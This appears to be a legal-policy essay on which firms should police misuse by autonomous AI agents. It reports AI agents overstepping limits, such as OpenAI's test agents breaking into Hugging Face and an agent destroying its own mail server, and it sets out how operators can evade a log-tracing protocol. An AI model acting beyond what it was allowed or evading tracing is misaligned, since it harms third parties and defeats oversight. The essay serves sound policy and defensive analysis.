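# Which Intermediaries Should Be Made Gatekeepers Against Misuse by Autonomous AI Agents

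## What a gatekeeper is and which firms an AI agent depends on

A gatekeeper is a third party that can prevent someone else's wrongdoing by withholding a service, and the law may require it to do so. Auditors, banks, employers and pharmacists all have such duties. Lawmakers now have to decide whether to place similar duties on the firms behind AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. An agent that commits fraud or breaks into a computer usually runs on a rented server, calls a model that another company operates, and moves money through a bank. Those firms did not plan the harm, but one of them might have prevented it by refusing service. Lawmakers who want to use that power have to choose among the firms, because every check costs money and turns away some honest customers.

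### The pharmacist and the forged prescription

A pharmacist can stop a forger from getting opioids by refusing the forged prescription, because the pills are kept behind the counter. US law makes pharmacists partly responsible for what they dispense. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of issue of prescription* (1971), a prescription for a controlled substance must come from an individual practitioner, for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of practice. The prescriber is responsible for proper prescribing, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". Anyone who knowingly fills a sham prescription faces penalties, as does the person who issued it. As worded, the rule does not penalise a pharmacist who was fooled by a skilful forgery. Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) accordingly counts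 at least two gatekeepers, the first being the prescriber.

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the idea its standard form in *Gatekeepers* (1986). He asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they could have prevented, even though they were neither its main authors nor its main beneficiaries. His examples included lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. He saw gatekeeper liability as a supplement to primary liability, under which the party that commits the wrong remains liable. He also set conditions for using it, because enlisting third parties has costs, like any other form of enforcement.

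*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) cites Kraakman for the distinction between gatekeepers, who prevent misconduct, and whistleblowers, who report it. A pharmacist who fills a forged prescription and then calls the police has acted as a whistleblower, because the customer already has the pills. Banks can have both duties. They must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities when they suspect that a transaction involves crime, and they may also have to refuse the customer. The distinction matters more with AI agents, because an agent can finish a long series of transfers before any official reads the report.

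A refusal hurts more when the firm that refuses is hard to replace. A company that dislikes its auditor's verdict can take its business elsewhere, and Van Loo argues that this weakens auditors and other traditional gatekeepers. A firm that controls access to a market has more power. Facebook, for example, can seriously damage an app developer by ending the relationship, and US regulators have used this kind of power by requiring large firms to police their business partners. The firms that serve agents also differ in how easily they can be replaced. An operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys an agent and holds the accounts it uses, can replace a small cloud host fairly easily but would find it much harder to do without any bank.

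Four legal terms recur in arguments about such duties. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a firm to verify who a customer is before serving them, as when a pharmacist must check an identity card. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the liable party took reasonable care, so the pharmacist would be liable even for a forgery that nobody could have spotted. Negligence is liability only for failing to take reasonable care, so a pharmacist who checked with reasonable care would not be liable. A safe harbour frees a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions, which for the pharmacist might be phoning the prescriber's office and keeping a note of the call.

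Scholars disagree about the right rule even in long-established fields. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2001) proposed making investment banks, accountants and law firms strictly liable for an agreed share, such as ten per cent, of the damages their clients pay for securities fraud. Having investigated diligently would no longer be a defence. He complained that these firms spent heavily on securing that defence while missing more and more frauds.

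### Two other meanings of the word

Partnoy also said that legal scholars had not made clear which gate a gatekeeper keeps, or who stands on either side of it. The word has since become even less clear, because people writing about AI use it in at least two other ways.

In EU competition law, a gatekeeper is a very large platform that businesses must go through to reach customers. The European Commission's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) describes such platforms as bottlenecks whose position can let them act as private rule makers. According to the think tank Bruegel, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if it has either an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also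 designate a firm on qualitative grounds such as customer lock-in. It did so in December 2026 for Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the first cloud services designated, as Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* reported. Newer AI companies mostly fall outside the Act. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, notes that the Commission cannot designate a company for its AI services alone unless those services fit a listed category such as search engines, browsers or virtual assistants.

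The DMA requires a powerful firm to deal fairly with the businesses that depend on it and to keep its market open, whereas a duty to prevent misuse requires a firm to shut some customers out. These duties are nearly opposite, and Amazon and Microsoft could have both. A cloud host that cuts off a suspicious customer might then have to show that it was trying to prevent misuse and not to harm a competitor.

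Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* uses the word in the other sense, for firms that help companies validate their compliance with AI regulation. They include established auditors and law firms, new specialist firms, and bodies whose role is created by an AI law, such as the "notified bodies" that assess products under the EU AI Act. These firms certify compliance rather than supply servers or move money. Langenbucher rejects strict liability for them, partly because terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled definition that a court could use to judge a certificate. Her argument is weaker for a bank or cloud host that must cut off a fraudster, because fraud has long had a settled legal definition, though it is still difficult to decide whether a particular customer is committing it.

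### One task and the firms behind it

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains the word's older meaning in agency law, where an agent acts for a principal in dealings with a third party, such as a seller, who needs to know whom the deal will bind. The operator of an AI agent roughly corresponds to the principal.

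Most agents consist of a fairly modest program wrapped around a model that runs elsewhere. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the exchange between them. The program accepts a request from the user and sends it to the model with the desired outcome and a list of available tools. The model returns text and instructions for those tools. The program approves the instructions and runs the tools, the tools return their results, and the cycle repeats. The paper infers that the program, because it is downstream of the model, is responsible for accepting the model's recommendations and activating the tools. That puts responsibility close to the operator, although many operators will have bought the program from someone else and could not explain how it approves instructions.

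Suppose the owner of a car repair shop wants an agent to keep her shelves stocked. She gets the agent software from an app store, along with an add-on that reads suppliers' catalogues, and installs it on a server she rents from a cloud host. Each morning the software sends the stock list to a model API provider, a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it over the internet. The model returns an instruction to search for brake pads. The software opens a supplier's website, logs in with the shop's account and fills a basket. After another exchange with the model, it pays with the shop's card, and a payment rail, in this case a card network, carries the money to the supplier's bank. If the agent were given a list of stolen cards instead, it would follow the same steps and rely on the same firms to commit fraud.

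| Firm | What it supplies | Its usual contract with the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Model API provider | The model's replies, typically at a price per unit of text | Terms of service and a usage policy, with an account and an access key |
| Cloud host | The servers or AI chips on which the agent software runs | A rental agreement with rules on acceptable use |
| Payment rail | The movement of money | An account or card agreement with a bank or card issuer; the network behind it deals mainly with the banks |
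| App store | The agent software, its add-ons and their updates | User terms with the operator, and a separate agreement with the software's developer |
| Destination website | The information, account or goods that the agent is after | Terms of use for account holders; often nothing firm with a mere visitor |

The contracts matter because they normally give a firm the power to refuse service. A firm that has verified its customer and reserved the right to stop serving them can act without asking a court. A firm whose contract is with someone else has to act through that party, as a card network does through a bank.

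Real chains are more complicated than the repair shop's. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes agents whose model, fine-tuning, tools and stored memory come from different parties, and notes that one party rarely controls all of them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that several deployers may work in sequence or in parallel, so that no single actor has a complete picture of the system. Some chains also have fewer links. Anyone can run the files of an open-weight model without the developer's permission or knowledge, so an operator who downloads one does not need a model API provider. If she runs it on her own machine, she does not need a cloud host either. A single company may also sell the model, the agent software and the server together.

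Existing AI law covers only some of the firms in this chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers of those systems. A bank that only processes an agent's payment fits none of these categories, nor does a shop whose website the agent visits.

The destination website differs from the other firms on the list because it may be the victim. In *Pharmaceutical Gatekeepers*, a study of ineffective medicines, Darrow (2014) distinguishes most of Kraakman's gatekeepers, who withhold support from a wrongdoer, from a doctor who declines to prescribe a worthless drug and so keeps a potential victim from the drug's seller. A website that locks agents out does much the same, with itself or its users as the potential victims. Banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts, according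 to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

A blanket block on agents also stops customers who want an agent to pay their electricity bill. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a division of responsibility for such cases. The website would be responsible for negligent security, for arbitrarily excluding certified agents, and for refusing one without giving logged reasons. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the authority the agent received, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions. The paper concedes that its economic model does not yield a unique liability rule, so this division is more a proposal about fairness and incentives than a result of the model.

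### Harm that the operator intends, and harm that nobody ordered

In intended misuse, the operator wants the harm. Examples are the fraudster with the stolen cards and someone who sets an agent to break into a company's network. These cases closely resemble the forged prescription, because a person with a bad purpose needs services from people who do not share it.

An agent can also do harm without its operator's intent. The repair shop's agent might misread the stock list and order four thousand brake pads, or get around a supplier's access controls to complete a purchase. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) discusses a recorded case from the study *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent named Ash destroyed its own mail server. The agent, its owner, the model provider and the outsider who talked the agent into it might each be blamed, but the paper reports that none of them bears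 clear responsibility under current frameworks.

The division is harder to apply when an outsider is involved. The outsider may well have meant harm, but was not the operator, held none of the accounts and had no contract with the cloud host or the model API provider. To a gatekeeper, the event looks like an accident that happened to a respectable customer.

The theory of gatekeeping developed around deterring people, with gatekeepers used where the threat of punishment is too weak. Much of it assumes a wrongdoer, so it fits unintended harm poorly. A KYC check on the repair shop would return a true name and an honest business, and the gatekeeper would have no good reason to refuse the owner in advance. Fines and prison do not deter software, and the agent has no guilty purpose for a gatekeeper to detect. The gatekeeper can only watch what the agent does, and the firms in the chain differ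 greatly in how much of that they can observe.

Still, people decide how much freedom to give an agent and how closely to supervise it, and liability can make them more careful about both. *AI Agents and the Law* draws on agency law to argue that if principals could keep the gains from their agents' dealings and disown the harms, third parties would stop dealing with agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also looks to agency law for a rule that would make those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents liable. It warns, though, that agency law holds specialists to a higher standard of care. An agent built for tax advice would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent that gives the same advice, and large developers might respond by not building the specialised one.

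Most of that is ordinary liability for one's own carelessness, which doesn't require a gatekeeper. A third party can help in narrower ways, by halting an agent that has started to do damage or by making its own component safer. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that some risks, such as the output of prohibited content, are easier to control in the model than in every product built on it. Other risks arise only once the model is built into a particular agent with particular tools, and the model's provider could not have foreseen them. Developers may have to pay for harm from some of those risks too. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that one developer has warned investors it may face claims over its agents' autonomous actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

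## Deciding whether a third party should police misuse at all

Punishing the wrongdoer is the ordinary way to enforce a law. A lawmaker who also wants to enlist a bank or a cloud host has to explain why punishment is not enough and why that firm could do better. Kraakman set out four conditions for justifying this, and Zittrain (2006) found in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* that many internet disputes fit them.

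### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman set four conditions for making a third party police misconduct. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must fail to deter it. Private firms must have too little incentive to stop it on their own. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers are available. Legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burdens on innocent third parties, such as friction between the gatekeeper and its honest customers.

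The word "practicable" matters most in the first condition. A penalty S deters a thief who stands to gain g only if p × S is greater than g, where p is the chance of getting caught. If the gain is $10,000 and the police catch one thief in a thousand, the penalty would have to cost the thief more than $10 million. Misuse of agents meets the condition when the agent lets its operator hide, because p is then tiny. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the evidence linking an agent to its operator is split across several parties. In 2026, an agent broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The company had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the responsible vendor from the attack traffic and ask it to step in. The connection emerged only when two investigations came together.

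If tracing were cheap and reliable, the first condition would not hold for any operator the courts can reach. The paper proposes a protocol that would let a victim send the vendor a record of what the agent did, which the vendor would match to a session and an account. The vendor could then warn the operator or end the deployment, so better tracing would itself create some gatekeeping, though only after a complaint.

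The second condition concerns private incentives, which are weak when the victims are strangers to the firm. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI systems acting in public should do so through registered legal entities, argues that voluntary registration would fall short for this reason. Market pressure works only where people can choose whom they deal with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle had no such choice. Some counterparties, such as money launderers, prefer anonymity. Even honest firms may prefer not to look closely, because verification costs money, delays transactions and drives some business away. The condition is not met where the firm already bears the loss. For example, a payment company that had to refund every fraudulent transfer from its own funds would watch for fraud without a new law.

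The third condition is the hardest to meet online. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, but Zittrain writes that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software. The newest file-sharing networks had no central website or service to shut down. Open-weight models are the equivalent for AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU AI Act places its most specific duties against misuse on providers of the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk. Yet anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can bypass the safeguards added downstream. A duty on a model API provider therefore meets the condition only when the misuse requires a model that the operator cannot get elsewhere.

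It is more useful to ask how much misuse a duty would stop, and how much would move to another supplier, than to read "reliably" literally, which would rule out almost every firm on the internet. A duty that stops half of all attempted frauds may be worth having, but it only adds costs if every fraudster switches to a competitor.

The fourth condition concerns the cost of detection, which depends on how much the gatekeeper has to understand. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know a client well enough to make finer judgements. A bouncer can check a card number against a list of stolen cards. It takes a chaperone to tell a criminal's agent from one that a company has hired to test its own defences, because both probe the network in much the same way. The condition holds when the firm can recognise misuse from data it already has, but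 not when it would have to investigate every customer's purpose. Operators of early online message boards faced a similar problem with defamation, because screening it out would have required them to judge whether each post was true.

### The case for enlisting internet service providers

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, applied similar reasoning to computer viruses and worms. They argued that the law can leave third parties alone if victims can easily identify the wrongdoers and collect full compensation from them, and if the parties can easily negotiate over who should bear the risk. In their example, a retailer and a delivery driver who can pay for any accident will agree on sensible precautions, such as a morning inspection of the van, no matter which of them is legally liable. If the driver cannot pay in full, the retailer can leave the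 risk with the driver, and accident victims go partly uncompensated.

Virus writers fail the first test badly. They route their messages through convoluted paths, and their programs often lie idle until they are hard to trace. Some estimates put the cost of prominent viruses and worms in the billions of dollars, far more than any individual could pay. Prison makes up only part of the difference, since juries hesitate to impose very long sentences for non-violent crimes. Internet service providers control the point at which malicious code enters the public network. Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002) adds that they are easy to identify and sanction, unlike their users.

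Lichtman and Posner gave two reasons for making a third party liable. The first is control, meaning the party can detect or deter the harm. The second is what economists call activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity takes place. Even if an employer can do nothing more to make its drivers careful, it should perhaps pay for part of their accidents, because delivery prices will then reflect the damage and customers will order fewer deliveries.

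A third party's ability to reduce misconduct is not enough to justify making it responsible for doing so. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring calling patterns, but it would invade its customers' privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls. An employer could fine workers for fighting in bars at the weekend, but the state can fine them just as well and can also imprison them. Lichtman and Posner therefore ask whether the third party can influence the wrongdoer more effectively than the government can. They are also suspicious of firms that deliberately make themselves powerless, such as taxi companies that set up each cab as a separate corporation. They accept Hamdani's concern that internet providers facing liability might drop some lawful customers, and would use subsidies to keep those customers online.

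Their argument also applies to AI agents, with one important difference. All of a subscriber's traffic passes through the internet provider, so it is a natural place for a check. The firms behind an agent each handle one part of the task, and an operator can do without some of them. Anyone proposing a gatekeeper therefore has to show, for each firm and each kind of misuse, that the firm can control that misuse.

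### Three operators

Whether Kraakman's first condition is met depends on the operator. If an identifiable company's agent breaks into a competitor's computers, the company has assets to lose, and its managers have reputations and can go to prison. Fines and damages should deter it about as well as they deter other corporate wrongdoing, so the case for a gatekeeper is weak. The case is stronger when the damage may exceed what the company can pay, which gives it too little reason to be careful, or when the victim may be unable to find out whose agent it was, as Hugging Face was at first. A duty to keep records and help trace agents would deal with the second problem, and it is much lighter than a duty to police customers.

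An anonymous criminal abroad easily meets the first condition. Even identifying the criminal may achieve little. In 2020 US prosecutors dropped charges against Russian entities in the Concord case because the defendants had "no exposure to meaningful punishment in the event of a conviction". Such a criminal is also the operator most willing to use false documents, switch suppliers or run a downloaded model. Gatekeeping is therefore most likely to fail the third condition against the operators who most clearly justify it under the first.

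The careless hobbyist with no assets is a harder case. Lichtman and Posner discussed a similar person, a grandmother who clicks on every malicious link. They thought that the argument for making third parties police misuse because wrongdoers are beyond the law's reach was weak in her case, since she is easy to find and could probably pay for her small share of the total damage. Agents weaken that reasoning because a single hobbyist's agent could cause a loss many times larger than its owner's savings.

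Proving fault may also be difficult. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that negligence in UK law requires foreseeable harm, and that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction. A user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, and may be responsible if the email is defamatory. But a user may not foresee a crime the agent commits while pursuing a broader goal. According to the paper, negligence is likely to become more relevant as the risks of agents become better known.

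Damages are thus a weak threat to the hobbyist, so the first condition is at least partly met if "misconduct" can include carelessness. Prevention should be easier than with the criminal, because someone who never wanted the harm has little reason to evade a spending limit or look for a supplier without one. The activity-level argument also fits this case better, because a provider that paid for some accidents could include their cost in its price.

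### Victims, capacity and the cost of refusing

The most detailed recent account of the factors is Spier and Van Loo's *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025), which challenges the broad immunity that US law gives online platforms for harm done by their users. Like Lichtman and Posner, Spier and Van Loo start with wrongdoers who cannot be found or cannot pay, then ask who gets hurt.

The case for liability is strongest when the victims are bystanders. A celebrity whose face appears in a fake pornographic video suffers whether or not she uses the site that spreads it, and the site loses little by ignoring her. A platform has more reason to protect its own users, who may leave. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument against product liability for widely sold products. Buyers already pay more for safer goods, they argued, so lawsuits may add little safety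 for their cost. Spier and Van Loo reply that platform users often do not know the risks, and that habit and impatience keep some who do know them from leaving.

The same distinction applies to agents. If an intruder's agent locks a hospital's files, the hospital may have no dealings with the company that supplied the model, in which case it cannot punish that company by taking its business elsewhere. A shop owner whose own agent orders too many brake pads can switch to another model supplier, so the current one already has a reason to prevent such mistakes. The case for a legal duty is therefore stronger when an agent harms strangers than when it harms its operator.

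Spier and Van Loo's next factor is whether the firm can prevent harm at a reasonable cost. They want courts to consider what a firm could do, technically and financially, rather than what it has done so far. In a 1995 defamation case, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its message boards, and acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to be more passive. Such a rule rewards firms for not screening. Platforms can also do far more today than in 1995. Facebook disables over a billion accounts a year, mostly automatically, although that figure alone does not measure how much harm this prevents or how many accounts are disabled by mistake.

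The size of the penalty affects whether a firm refuses the right customers. Spier and Van Loo give an example in which a bad actor's content causes harm H of 40 to others, gives users a benefit B of 15 and earns the platform revenue R. If R is 10, the total benefit is 25, which is less than the harm, so the platform should remove the content. If R is 30, the total benefit is 45, which exceeds the harm, so on these numbers the content should stay. A platform that must pay the full harm of 40 will remove the content in both cases. If it pays only the net harm, H − B = 25, it will remove the content when R is 10 and keep it when R is 30. To apply this formula, a court would need to put a number on B, and Spier and Van Loo admit that setting damages will not be easy.

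On whether liability discourages innovation, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that manufacturers' research spending rose with liability risk at low to moderate levels and fell when the risk was high. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to create incentives, since injured people typically receive less than half of what defendants pay. The effect on prices may be worse. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier considered a gun market in which criminals will pay more than hunters. If manufacturers pay for shootings and raise their prices, hunters leave the market faster than criminals do. Fraudsters may likewise value access to an AI agent more than hobbyists do. If so, a duty that raises everyone's price without identifying the fraudsters could leave a supplier with a higher share of fraudsters among its customers.

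Industry often argues that liability favours large firms over small ones, but Spier and Van Loo cite a study that counts against this. In the study, which covered hazardous industries from 1967 to 1980, growing liability risk led to about 20 percent more small corporations in the US economy. This increase may be undesirable, since small firms may have entered partly because they had little to lose in a lawsuit. A thinly funded cloud host could enter the market for the same reason.

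### Whether gatekeeping can be justified at all

Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, doubts that a convincing case can be made for holding gatekeepers liable. He compares gatekeeper liability with individual liability, which falls on the wrongdoers, and enterprise liability, which falls on their company. Adding gatekeepers is justified only if the combination deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives. Showing this means establishing many complex conditions, which is hard to do, and Tuch concludes that gatekeeper regimes are "difficult if not impossible to justify" to policymakers wary of new liability.

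A new duty can also interfere with existing ones. Tuch examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels under which gatekeepers would report suspected wrongdoing to regulators and receive immunity in return. An underwriter, the bank that sells a company's new shares to investors, must already investigate the company to avoid liability for fraud. Narrow immunity could make reporting a suspicion riskier for the underwriter, because a court might treat the suspicion as a warning that called for deeper investigation. If the immunity were broad, the underwriter could file a report and stop investigating. A cloud host that gained immunity by reporting suspicious customers would be tempted to do the same.

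The best reply is that Tuch was writing about corporate wrongdoing, where there is usually a company to sue and employees to prosecute. Direct liability achieves very little against an anonymous criminal abroad, so gatekeeper liability can improve on it much more easily. Spier and Van Loo add that leaving platforms immune also rests on assumptions about incentives, since it amounts to setting damages at zero. They would keep primary liability on the wrongdoer and make the platform liable for the remainder. Tuch supports the Gadinis and Mangels proposal despite his doubts, which suggests he does not require proof of every condition before trying a new duty.

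This reply works only for operators whom direct liability cannot reach, so Tuch's objection stands for an identifiable, solvent company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it unclear whether existing liability frameworks suit AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and many parties share responsibility. This difficulty weakens direct liability, but it also makes it harder to prove which gatekeeper could have prevented a given harm. Anyone proposing a gatekeeper duty should therefore name the operators and the misuse it is meant to stop, and compare it with direct liability for those cases.

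### Questions to ask about any candidate firm

1. Which operators would the duty stop, and can victims or prosecutors find them and make them pay? If they can, direct liability or a duty to help trace agents may be enough.
2. How serious is the harm, and does it fall on the firm's own customers or on strangers?
3. What does the firm lose today when misuse gets through, and what does it earn from the customers responsible?
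4. If the firm refuses an operator, where can that operator go next, and how much time, money or capability would the move cost?
5. What would the firm need to know to tell misuse from lawful use, and does it already have that information?
6. What could the firm do if it tried? If it is unable to act, did it choose the contract or technology that makes it so?
7. Could the police or a regulator do the same job better?
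8. How many lawful customers would the firm turn away or charge more, and who else would lose by it?
9. Does the firm have enough assets, and enough presence in the country, for a penalty to matter?
10. What duties does the firm already have, and would the new one give it a reason to neglect them?

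## Finding which firm can see the misuse and which can stop it

The victim of a harmful agent sees what the agent did but usually cannot tell whose account it ran on. The model API provider knows the account and records the calls to the model, but does not see their effects in the outside world. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes this as an observability gap. The provider cannot see the tools that act on the model's replies, and the operator's software may rewrite a victim's message before passing it to the model.

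Investigators can close the gap in a single case by combining platform records, financial trails and legal process. According to the paper, these methods work, but each incident needs a separate investigation across several organisations, while a single operator can run many agents at once. Lawmakers choosing a gatekeeper therefore need to know what each firm sees in its normal business, how early, and what it could do about it.

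### One scam, firm by firm

Suppose an operator uses an agent to advertise flats he does not own. The agent copies photographs from old listings, posts them on a rental website and answers enquiries by text message. It asks anyone who seems keen for a $900 deposit to hold the flat. It holds 200 conversations at once. A typical victim pays on the third day and discovers the fraud on the tenth, when she arrives to move in and finds someone else living there.

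Most of this looks like ordinary lettings work, since an honest letting agency also writes to many strangers and asks them for deposits. It is fraud because the operator has no right to let the flats, and the text that passes through the model might not reveal that. The model API provider could detect the scam on the first day if a careless operator told the agent that the flats were fake, but a careful operator would tell the agent that it works for a letting agency.

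| Firm | What it sees | What it cannot see | How soon it could act | What it could shut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App store | The download of a general-purpose messaging agent | What the operator does with it | Before the scam starts, but with no reason to | The software and its updates |
| Cloud host | A paying customer, a busy server and the volume of traffic | The content of encrypted messages, unless it inspects the server | Any time, but probably only after a complaint | The server and everything else on it |
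| Model API provider | The account, the operator's instructions and the text of the conversations | Whether the flats exist and whether anyone has paid | The first day if the instructions give the fraud away, otherwise after a complaint | All 200 conversations at once |
| Rental website | The adverts, the copied photographs and the advertiser's account | The text messages and the payments | Within minutes, if it compares photographs | The adverts and the account |
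| Phone company | A new number that writes to many strangers | Whether the flats exist, and any payments | Within hours, once the volume stands out | The number |
| Victim's bank | A large payment to someone she has never paid before | The advert and the conversation, unless she describes them | The third day, before the money leaves | That one payment |
| Operator's bank | Deposits from many strangers, followed by quick withdrawals | What the strangers think they are paying for | After the first few deposits | The account and any money still in it |

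The model API provider sees the most text and can stop every conversation with one decision, but the operator can then open an account with a competitor. The victim's bank sees far less and can protect only its own customer, but it can prevent the loss even after the deception has succeeded. The operator's bank sees a clearer pattern than either, but only once several people have paid. In this scam the rental website may have the best early evidence, because copied photographs are a direct sign of the fraud. If the agent found its victims by texting random numbers instead, the website would see nothing.

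The operator might instead be an honest letting agency whose agent keeps taking deposits for a flat that is already let. Every firm in the table would see much the same activity as before, but the agency's name would be real and the deposits would still be in its account. A phone call to the agency would probably end the problem faster than refusing it service. When harm is unintended, a firm that can reach the operator may be more useful than one that can cut off its service.

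### The Hugging Face intrusion

Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and were inside its production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had not intended them to attack anyone outside the company. Each company discovered part of what had happened, but for several days neither knew that the other had discovered the rest.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses language models to sort security alerts, which flagged the break-in by connecting several of them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but the company did not rank them highly enough or connect them in time. Its security team cut the attacker's network access on 13 July.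 When Hugging Face went public on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events and a good idea of which passwords and keys the attacker had touched. It did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

OpenAI had the missing information but did not recognise it. The technical report that OpenAI later published lists several earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool caught agents scanning the company's internal research network, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut it down, and testing resumed two days later. On 17 July, having read about the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*,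 dates this contact to 16 July.)

Stolen credentials connected OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about strange activity inside its own network, but nothing yet tied that activity to Hugging Face. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left in a storage account at a third company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that it had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

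This case was unusually easy in some respects. OpenAI had both built and operated the models, so one company held the relevant records, and OpenAI and Hugging Face cooperated once they were in touch. Even so, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. One reason, according to a Reuters account relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, is that OpenAI tests many models at once and collects enormous amounts of data on them. Forlini adds that the research groups METR and Redwood Research counted 700 agents in the attack.

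A provider's monitoring of paying customers might have done better. OpenAI (2026) said in its public statement that it had run the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and its technical report says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. No outsider has tested that claim against this attack. After the incident, the company described new monitoring that judges an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step separately. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Stephen Casper of Harvard says such monitoring should be standard. A provider can hold all the evidence and still miss the misuse, so a legal duty would have to specify what the provider must look for in its records, and how quickly.

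Other firms saw smaller parts of the attack. The agents took over a container, an isolated space on a server, that a customer had rented from the cloud host Modal, and launched attacks from it. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. A KYC check would have identified that customer rather than the attacker. The agents also used Hugging Face accounts whose owners had let their credentials leak onto the internet. They passed commands through public services, including more than a hundred single-use addresses at a site for capturing web requests, according to noze. Each of those services could carry its part of the attack without knowing that it belonged to a larger one.

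The incident also produced a false alarm against the victim. When Hugging Face began investigating the break-in, it sent the attack logs to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the providers had no way to tell that the customer had just been attacked. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead.

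### Tracing an agent through its provider's logs

In the tracing protocol from *Who Owns This Agent?*, an investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content (a "canary") where the agent will read it. The investigator notes the time and asks each participating provider to search its logs for the canary within a narrow window around that time. The provider returns a ranked list of matching sessions or acts on them itself. Because the provider runs the search internally, the investigator does not see other customers' conversations.

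In the rental scam, a police officer could pose as a tenant and include a made-up reference code in a text message to the agent. The agent would pass the message to its model, and the code would appear in the provider's log next to the operator's account. In the paper's tests with operators who were not trying to hide, a search found every code placed in a conversation. Ordinary processing sometimes removed codes placed on web pages before they reached the model, depending on where on the page they were.

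An operator who knows about the method can have another program reword every incoming message, which destroys the code. The paper therefore proposes marking the meaning of the text. The investigator secretly picks, say, five traits from a long list, such as a mood, a topic or a habit of speech, and writes messages that display them. The provider's software then looks for sessions that show at least three or four of the five. The agent is supposed to need these traits to do its job, so that removing them makes it perform worse.

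| Setting | Marked sessions found, no evasion | Found after simple rewording | Found when the operator knows the list of traits | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The result for conversations is the most worrying because they are the setting closest to a scam. Someone who knows the list of possible traits, but not which five the investigator chose, can defeat the search about four times in five. With nine traits, the provider still found 84.7% of the marked conversations after the operator rewrote the messages, and the rewriting removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. An agent that loses that many details will work poorly as a letting agent, although some scams might still succeed.

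These results come from laboratory tests, and no provider has yet reported running the search on live customers' logs. A language model wrote the conversations, the hacking tasks were fifteen custom-built puzzles, and the false-match rate for hacking was estimated from only 150 sessions. For web pages and hacking tasks, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find.

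The protocol also depends on the provider keeping logs that tie each session to an account, searching them honestly, and not telling the operator about the request. The investigator must also be able to reach the agent. This is easy if the agent answers messages, but if it only contacts others, the investigator must guess where it will go next and place a marker there. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing. A successful search identifies only an account, which may belong to someone whose access key a criminal has stolen.

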